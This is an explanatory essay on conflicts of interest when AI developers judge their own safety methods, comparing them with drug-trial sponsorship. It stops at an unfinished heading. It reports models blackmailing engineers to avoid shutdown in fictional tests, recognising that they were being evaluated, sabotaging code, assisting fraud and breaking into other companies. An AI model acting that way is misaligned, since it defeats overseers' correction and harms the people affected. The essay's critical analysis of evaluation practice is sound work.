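# Conflicts of interest when AI developers are the main authorities on their own safety methods

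## What is the conflict of interest, and why does the expertise sit inside the companies?

The companies that train and sell advanced AI models, called developers here, also produce much of the evidence about whether those models are safe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI design their own safety methods, which are the training, filters and tests that are supposed to make a model behave safely or show that it does. They try these methods on their own models and decide which results to publish. Governments, customers and journalists rely on those results because few people outside the companies have studied the models as closely. But a developer that announces a successful safety method also stands to gain if people believe it, which is what medicine and accounting have long called a conflict of interest.

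Anthropic made a claim of this kind in May 2026. A year earlier, the company had put AI models into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the same test.

Anyone with an account could check that score by putting a similar dilemma to a released Claude model and counting the threats. But the score's value as evidence depends on how Anthropic trained the model, and outsiders know only what the company tells them about that. In this case it told them a good deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the same work, discloses that two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were trained on invented dilemmas built much like the test.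 In its experiments, this sort of training lowered the blackmail rate but did not change the rate of misbehaviour on separate audits. So the first model to get a perfect score had practised on dilemmas similar to the test. Later models had not, which makes their perfect scores better evidence, but outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the scores alone.

### A judgement about the situation

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medical ethics. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined one as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is usually money, but it can also be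 promotion, recognition or favours to friends or students. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine adjusted the wording, and the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence. The change from a tendency to a risk makes it clearer that a conflict can exist even when nothing has gone wrong.

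For a safety researcher at a developer, the primary interest is an accurate answer about whether the method works. Salary, shares and standing in the company are secondary interests. The committee calls most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable; they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The conflict exists whether or not secondary interests ever influence the researcher's judgment, so saying that a researcher has a conflict of interest describes their situation and does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

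People still take offence, and the committee considered two replies that they tend to make. The first is that others should look at their record. The committee answers that outsiders can seldom infer motives from a long series of small decisions, and that seriously trying to would be intrusive and slow. The second, better reply is that others should ignore their finances and judge their results. The committee answers that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage. This answer applies more strongly to AI than to medicine, because an outsider with all the necessary training may still lack the model and the data.

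Some hard choices inside a developer are clashes between two duties, which the committee calls conflicts of obligation rather than conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lets it cut material from published reports to protect trade secrets or to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. Withholding dangerous information sets two duties to the public against each other, while withholding a trade secret sets a duty to the public against a commercial interest. A reader who sees only that something was cut has to rely on the company's stated reason to know which conflict was involved.

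### Three claims that sound alike

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a safety method works or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Such a statement might mean that the method worked in a test, that it works in the product people use, or that the remaining risk is worth taking. Readers often confuse these three meanings, though each needs separate evidence.

The blackmail result only describes how models behaved in a test. Anthropic describes the perfect score as models that "never engage in blackmail", without adding "in this evaluation". The Next Web (2026) then extended the claim to the product, reporting that the company had eliminated the behaviour from its production models. Anthropic also concedes in the same post that its auditing cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Later case studies on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describe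 models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, either of which a model could do and still score zero for blackmail.

A model can behave very differently in tests than in the released product, because it may notice that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains that this was because the model had recognised that it was being evaluated. Developers also apply one measurement to several products. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, and added that Claude Fable 5 would be similar because both run on the same underlying model. The inference is sensible, but it relies on tests of a configuration that most customers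 never use.

Measurement alone cannot settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because somebody has to weigh possible harm to one group against benefit to another. Even the measurable part is getting harder to assess. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds, it said that confidence on the point now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The summary of the document that Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first put the alignment risk at "low", and on 25 June 2026 the company changed this to "very low" to match the body of the text. The error was harmless, but the company chooses both terms and no outside body defines the boundary between them.

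Developers make these claims in several kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers the model's hacking skills, its alignment and users' experiences of it. In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months, and for an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. A safety case is more demanding. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or usage setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still describes such arguments as an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

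At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether its argument is good enough. The board and a separate trust learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models already pose. The research organisation GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency, but notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic does not really dispute this, and says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

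### Why the knowledge is in the companies

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that most expertise in the safety of the strongest models is inside the companies that build them. Both support a bill in the US Congress to license outside verifiers. But they also write that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the relevant skill, so talent is not what is lacking. Both statements can be true if expertise means more than skill.

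Survey data also suggest that plenty of capable people study AI safety without working for a developer. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that 70.9% worked in academia. They recruited mainly through one conference and included governance and ethics specialists, so the figure can't be taken as the share for the whole field. Researchers outside the companies mainly lack access to the material they need.

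The first reason the expertise sits inside the companies is that they control access to their models. Outside evaluators, who don't work for the developer, have mostly tested its models through external interfaces before release. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. A few embedded evaluators now work inside the companies, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot scheme more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

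DeepLearning.AI's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, lists the architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert, though they argue for outside audits and several of them work for organisations that might carry them out. But they also find that readers can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

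The blackmail research shows what insiders can do with this access. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave, but misconduct on their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. They then matched their best results with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. They also removed single steps from the training process to see which ones mattered, and retrained base models, the raw versions that exist before a developer teaches a model how to behave. They describe working through many variants of the data as one of the most important parts of the job. Anthropic does not release its base models, so nobody outside could have run these experiments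 on Claude without the company's help.

Work of this kind also takes computing power, and developers have far more of it than universities do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Most of that will presumably serve customers, but even a small fraction would far exceed a university's budget. Developers also hold the records of what their models do in use. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Anthropic searched its own logs, which no outsider could have done, and discovered that Claude models had broken into three other companies months before.

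Pay is another reason the expertise sits inside the companies. About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly hold shares worth a combined $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), or about $44 million each on average. Individual holdings vary widely, but no university or charity can compete with that average.

### What the companies and their staff stand to gain

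The shares that help attract researchers also give them a financial stake in what they conclude about their company's safety methods. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and has since listed on Nasdaq, so bad news about its safety methods can now affect its share price. According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each co-founder held about 240 million shares at the time of the filing, worth around $14 billion, and all seven have promised to give most of that wealth away. The promise weakens personal enrichment as a motive, but a person who plans to fund good causes with shares still wants them to be worth a great deal. One of the seven is the chief executive, who has the final say on risk reports under a policy that would disqualify an outside reviewer for having a financial interest in Anthropic.

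Revenue depends on safety verdicts more directly, because a verdict can decide whether there is a product to sell. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, at an obvious cost in sales. Developers also have a legal interest in what their safety documents say. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices meet Californian and European requirements. When safety documents serve legal as well as scientific purposes, the people drafting them know that a frank sentence about a weakness may later be used in court. Developers also lobby over who will inspect them. OpenAI supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. These may be good bills, but OpenAI has an interest in their content because it will be subject to the inspectors they create.

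Other interests are not financial. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, observes that the wish for recognition pervades academic research as well, so a professor who sets out to refute a developer also has something at stake. Loyalty to a research programme is harder to spot. Anthropic had already committed to teaching Claude principles through a written constitution when its researchers tested that approach. Their impression was that it worked better than demonstrations alone, as the company had hypothesised. They may well be right, but this was also the result the company would have hoped for.

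All of these interests seem to push developers towards reassurance, but some critics suspect the opposite, that developers exaggerate danger to look powerful or to shape the rules in their favour. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear to capture its regulators, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar charge against large technology companies in 2023. The suspicion has some support from inside Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". That remark is evidence about why the team chose the demonstration, but it does not make the numbers false.

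The prospectus gave investors a calmer account, which Mowshowitz reads as playing down the danger quite a lot, with only a brief mention of existential risk. A developer can gain from alarm about how powerful AI is becoming and from reassurance about the product it sells. The blackmail test has served both purposes, first as a warning and a year later as proof of progress, so a reader cannot correct for the company's interest by always adjusting its claims in the same direction.

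The case for listening to company experts is still strong. They see evidence that nobody else sees, and they have disclosed some of the facts most damaging to developers' safety claims. Anthropic's own interpretability researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 was recognising its tests. Kutasov and colleagues volunteered that two commercial models had been trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail evaluation, which made the company's best headline result somewhat less impressive.

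Company experts also bear the blame if they are wrong. A developer whose safety method fails in public loses customers and risks lawsuits, while a commentator who misjudged the same method loses very little. How well this disciplines a company depends on whether anyone traces the failure to it. In the OpenAI case, the security team at the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion. Nobody, including Anthropic, noticed the three break-ins by Claude models when they happened, and as Freedman and Hadfield stress, the public learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them.

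## How can a company's interest distort a safety claim without anyone lying?

Before a safety claim reaches the public, people at the developer have chosen a danger to study, built a test, set a pass mark, picked the runs to report, written a summary and decided who may talk about it. Most of these choices could reasonably be made in several ways. A researcher who would never falsify a number may still favour the option that suits the employer, perhaps without noticing. Small biases at each step can add up to a misleading claim even if every sentence in it is true.

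A team that gets an alarming safety result will usually look for a bug, because the result would cost the company money if it were right, while a team that gets a reassuring result has less reason to look. Both teams are behaving sensibly, but over time the bugs that make a system look safer than it is are more likely to go unfixed than the bugs that cause false alarms.

Several of the best-documented cases in AI involve claims about a model's capabilities rather than its safety, but they are relevant here because developers rely on the same kinds of tests, scores and announcements for both.

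### Choosing the danger, the test and the pass mark

A developer decides what its researchers study, and outsiders rarely hear about the studies it chose not to run or publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who joined METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. According to Windows Central, Cunningham told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, rejected the charge in an internal memo. The dispute was about economic research, and the public knows of it only secondhand, but a research team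 can come to serve as an advocate for its company without anyone falsifying data.

Once a team has chosen a danger to test for, its result depends on how hard it tries to elicit it. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and the models it tried did badly at finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. Two months later Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, gave models a debugger, room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score on one group of these tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76. Meta had tested other companies' models as well as its own, and there is no sign that it wanted low scores; a simple test is easier to run. But a developer hoping to release a model would have had little reason to look for ways to raise its scores on these tests.

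A developer wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark and will spend money to get one. But on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or weapons knowledge, a low score clears the way to release. The developer therefore has no commercial reason to work for a high score on the tests where the public most needs that effort.

The developer also decides what score counts as too dangerous. Setting this threshold before testing constrains the developer, but if it revises the threshold afterwards, it can find honest reasons why the old one was too strict. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's policy makes a similar allowance for the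 danger from rivals' models. There is a reasonable case for these allowances, since one company's restraint prevents less harm when a rival already sells the same capability. But they make the threshold depend on what rivals release, and the company that judges whether the condition is met benefits if it is.

### Who owns the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Most people understood that the problems were private, so that no developer could prepare a model for them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25%. The same day, a new version of the benchmark's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

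Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finishing and whose solutions it would withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. It had been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it told only some and did not name the company.

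Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the forum post that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was genuine but could not vouch for it without a test on unseen problems.

Some readers of the post replied that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main worry. A team that can run a test whenever it likes can compare many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The test then shapes the model, even though the team can truthfully say the model never trained on the problems. A developer could do the same with a safety test by keeping whichever training method gives the lowest rate of misbehaviour on it.

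The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI ran it on FrontierMath in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. These differences may explain the whole gap, but the December score was still for a system that customers could not buy.

Near the top of the page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that funders keep ongoing evaluation outside the leading laboratories, with unseen test sets under strict access controls. FrontierMath would have met the first condition, because an outside body built it, but not the second, because a developer owned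 most of the questions.

### Which results get reported

Selective reporting is the easiest of these distortions to put into numbers. Suppose that a safety method is useless, and that luck gives it a 10% chance of looking good in any one test. It then has a 90% chance of looking bad each time. If the tests are independent, the chance that it looks bad in all eight of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43%. The chance of at least one good result is therefore

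1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

If a company tests an ineffective safety method eight times and publishes only the best result, that result will look encouraging more often than not.

Reporting only the best result weakens the evidence more than the 57% suggests. Suppose a method that works looks good in 80% of tests. If the company names one test in advance and the method passes, that result is eight times as likely from a working method as from a useless one (0.8 divided by 0.1). If the company instead reports the best of eight tests, a working method is almost certain to produce at least one success, and a useless one does so 57% of the time. The same published result is then less than twice as likely from a working method as from a useless one.

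Publishing the other seven results would settle the matter. If all seven were failures, the full record would be one success in eight. A useless method would produce that record 38% of the time, and a working one less than 0.01% of the time. The published success could therefore be accurate and honestly obtained even if the full record were strong evidence that the method doesn't work.

Real tests are seldom independent. Eight tests of one model with similar prompts will tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the 57%. But researchers usually have more chances than tests, because they can also vary the prompt, the scoring rule or when they stop. With 20 independent chances, the figure is 88%. Failures can also go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them. One may have been a pilot, another may have had a bug, and a third may belong to a team that has moved on to other work.

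Good engineers also try many versions of a method, as Kutasov and colleagues did in their blackmail research. Developers can guard against distortion by evaluating the winning version on a test that played no part in choosing it. The blackmail research used separate audits for this.

### How a true sentence misleads

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta praised the Maverick model's performance relative to its cost and reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the model Meta released was the one that earned the score.

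LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The ordinary version ranked below several older rivals.

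The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its customised version experimental. Meta told reporters that it tried out many variants but, as heise online noted, left out that the score did not belong to the freely available model.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was about to start his own company and may have held a grudge against Meta. But if his account is right, each of Meta's figures was real, and no single model produced them all. This is the best-of-eight problem with model versions instead of tests.

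The same mistake is easy to make in a safety summary. A qualifier can also get dropped after publication, as it was in The Next Web's report on the blackmail test. Longer documents have more room for caveats, but METR has also found faults in Anthropic's full risk reports.

### Who may speak

Employees who know about a weak test or a missing result could correct the record if their employer let them. Most companies review research before publication, and AI developers have good reasons to, since a paper can give away trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. But this review becomes a problem when the reviewers also protect the company's image. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence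 over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Miles Brundage, who later worked on the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI two months after that interview. Fortune reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also left because people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry. Both accounts come from people who had chosen to leave, and they describe the company as it was in 2024.

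Contracts can stop people from criticising an AI company after they leave it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter about this, six of them anonymously. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes their complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. OpenAI had also asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company, and had tied them to employees' shares. People bound by such an agreement may lose a fortune if they criticise the company but can praise it freely, so the public record favours the company even if nobody says anything false. OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it would release former staff from these promises. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*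 (2024), it replied to the letter that rigorous debate is crucial and that employees could use an anonymous "integrity hotline".

The argument returned more sharply in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI accused the three of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

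OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. It gave no details and did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

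The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model to The Information, a news site. They said Balesni had shared material with other companies as part of his work on monitoring, after taking care to remove sensitive details.

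Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former staff that it is unwilling to publish, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to describe their own conduct favourably. A developer must also be able to enforce rules on sensitive information, some of which is dangerous. But the effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that the dismissals had left current employees "afraid to speak", and an employee who cannot tell what the offence was will probably avoid anything like it. In this case, that could mean being less open with an evaluator the company had invited in.

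Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found systemic opacity in key areas of the industry and recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. In the OpenAI dispute, Korbak claims only to have done his job, not to have blown the whistle. A whistleblower law written for people who report wrongdoing might not cover an employee who answers an evaluator's questions.

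### Other explanations

Some bad evidence comes from plain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, having found errors in 42% of the set. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had therefore made models, including OpenAI's, look weaker at mathematics than they were. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for these errors, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

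Lack of time is another innocent explanation for a weak test, since a team with only a week to test a model may have no time for a better one. This can excuse the team, but it excuses the company less because the company set the release date. Rushed tests for dangerous abilities also tend to give reassuring results, because bringing out a hidden ability takes longer than missing it.

Academics with no product to sell also report results selectively. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated researchers who took common liberties with their data, such as measuring two outcomes and reporting the better one, or collecting more data when the first results weren't statistically significant. Four such liberties together raised the false-positive rate from the expected 5% to about 61%. The researchers they had in mind wanted publishable papers, so selective reporting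 at a developer is, on its own, weak evidence that money caused it.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of bias. Careless mistakes should raise and lower scores about equally often, whereas a company's interest should push capability scores up and danger scores down. Checking for this pattern requires many results from developers and from others on the same questions. Medical researchers have made that comparison for drug trials and found that company-funded trials favour the product more often, but few AI safety methods have yet had enough independent tests for a similar comparison.

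## What does medicine show about firms that test their own products?

Drug companies pay for, and often run, the trials that decide whether their products reach the market. Medical researchers have therefore had decades to measure the sponsorship effect, the tendency of studies paid for by a product's maker to favour the product more often than other studies do. The best-known measurement comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

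Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

The review had much less evidence on harms. Only four papers had compared sponsored studies with others on this point, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be less favorable to the product or much more favorable. This makes the review harder to apply to AI, because a developer may claim both that a safety method works, which resembles a claim that a drug works, and that the remaining risk is low, which resembles a claim about side effects.

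### Good methods did not remove the effect

Lundh and colleagues checked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality. They used the standard checklists for judging a trial, which cover items such as whether researchers assigned patients at random and kept track of those who dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly every item and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. The reviewers concluded that differences in what the checklists measure could not explain the bias.

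A checklist like this measures how well a trial answered its question, but the company may have chosen an easy question. It can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or with a rival's drug at too low a dose. It can also measure several outcomes and feature the one that improved, or run several trials and publish only the successes. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that the reviewers also mentioned "spin" in the conclusions. Their data support this, since conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

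Part of the effect may be innocent, because a company that drops weak drugs early will run its large trials on the stronger ones, which should succeed more often. But this cannot explain differences between studies of the same drugs. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed 89 economic studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. None of the 54 sponsored studies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, while 13 of the other 35 did.

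Nearly all of that gap came from studies of people who did not yet have heart disease, where 11 of 19 unsponsored studies were neutral or unfavourable. For patients who already had it, almost everyone agreed that statins were worth the money, whoever paid for the study. Sponsorship seems to have mattered most where the answer was debatable, and most judgements about AI risk are debatable too.

### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

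An outsider can see which results a company has left out only with a list of every trial it ran. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs. Companies must give it the results of all mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval, and it receives the protocols, or trial plans, before the trials start.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trial results published in medical journals. The files covered 74 trials and more than 12,000 patients. The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review.

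| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen the drugs succeed in 48 out of 51, or 94%. According to the FDA, they had succeeded in 38 out of 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the published trials made their average effect look 32% larger than it was.

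*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials and explains how a failed trial could be published as a success. In ten cases, the published article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Nobody could have detected this from the articles alone. That may be why Cochrane's reviewers, who worked from published comparisons, found no difference in selective reporting between sponsored and other studies.

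Turner returned to the question in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), which covered four newer antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. It found that companies had published all 15 positive trials accurately. Journals reported seven of the other 15 honestly, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The remaining two were published only as a pooled analysis, which reached statistical significance after a change in how it handled dropouts.

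The exaggeration of the average effect had halved, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no misreporting for the two newest drugs. But for vilazodone, approved in 2011, journals published two successful trials and none of the five that failed.

### The remedies, and where they fell short

Researchers who register a trial state its main outcome publicly before it starts. The US government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few people used it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on the effect of registration. It examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by a US public body, the National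 Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

Researchers had not preregistered any of the 30 trials published before 2000, and 17 of them (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. They had preregistered all 25 of the later trials, and only two (8%) reported such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half of the later trials might have looked like successes if the researchers could have picked the main outcome afterwards.

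Kaplan and Irvin do not attribute the whole drop to registration. Ordinary heart care had improved by then, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but the results may not apply to trials that companies run themselves.

Registration costs little money. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it for AI, although it reports that researchers in other fields say registration adds stress and lengthens projects. In medicine, the main weakness has been poor enforcement by journals. Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially require registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

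A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing. Posting costs little compared with running a trial, yet the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but its public records showed no fines in the previous five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). The agency also rejected a petition to impose fines, though it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). It sent its most recent formal letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

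The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Some surely do, but two lawyers who advise sponsors told Al-Faruque that many don't know they must report results or forget the deadline. Public institutions can be worse at reporting than companies. In France, 69% of company trials that finished in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

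FDA statisticians check a company's account of its own trial by reanalysing the data on individual patients, and they hold the company to the analysis it planned. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, which is otherwise critical of the evidence on these drugs, says this process leaves less room for manipulation. The process requires a large specialist staff, and a standard review takes most of a year.

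Reanalysis protects the approval decision better than it protects doctors and patients. The FDA knew about vilazodone's five failed trials when it approved the drug, and its reviews are public, but a doctor who relied on journals would have seen only the two successful ones. The regulator also depends on what a company tells it after approval. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for AI tests, cites the painkiller Vioxx as a warning. Merck obscured worrying data about the drug for five years before it left the market.

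Large trials often have a monitoring board of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of older women, stopped a trial of combined hormone therapy on its board's advice because the harms outweighed the benefits. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it.

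A trial that stops early collects less data. PREVENT, a trial of treatment against recurring blood clots, stopped once the benefit was clear, and Kaplan and Irvin think it might also have shown fewer deaths if it had run to the end. A board's powers are also limited. In company trials, the sponsor usually appoints the members, and they have no say over which results the sponsor publishes.

### How AI differs

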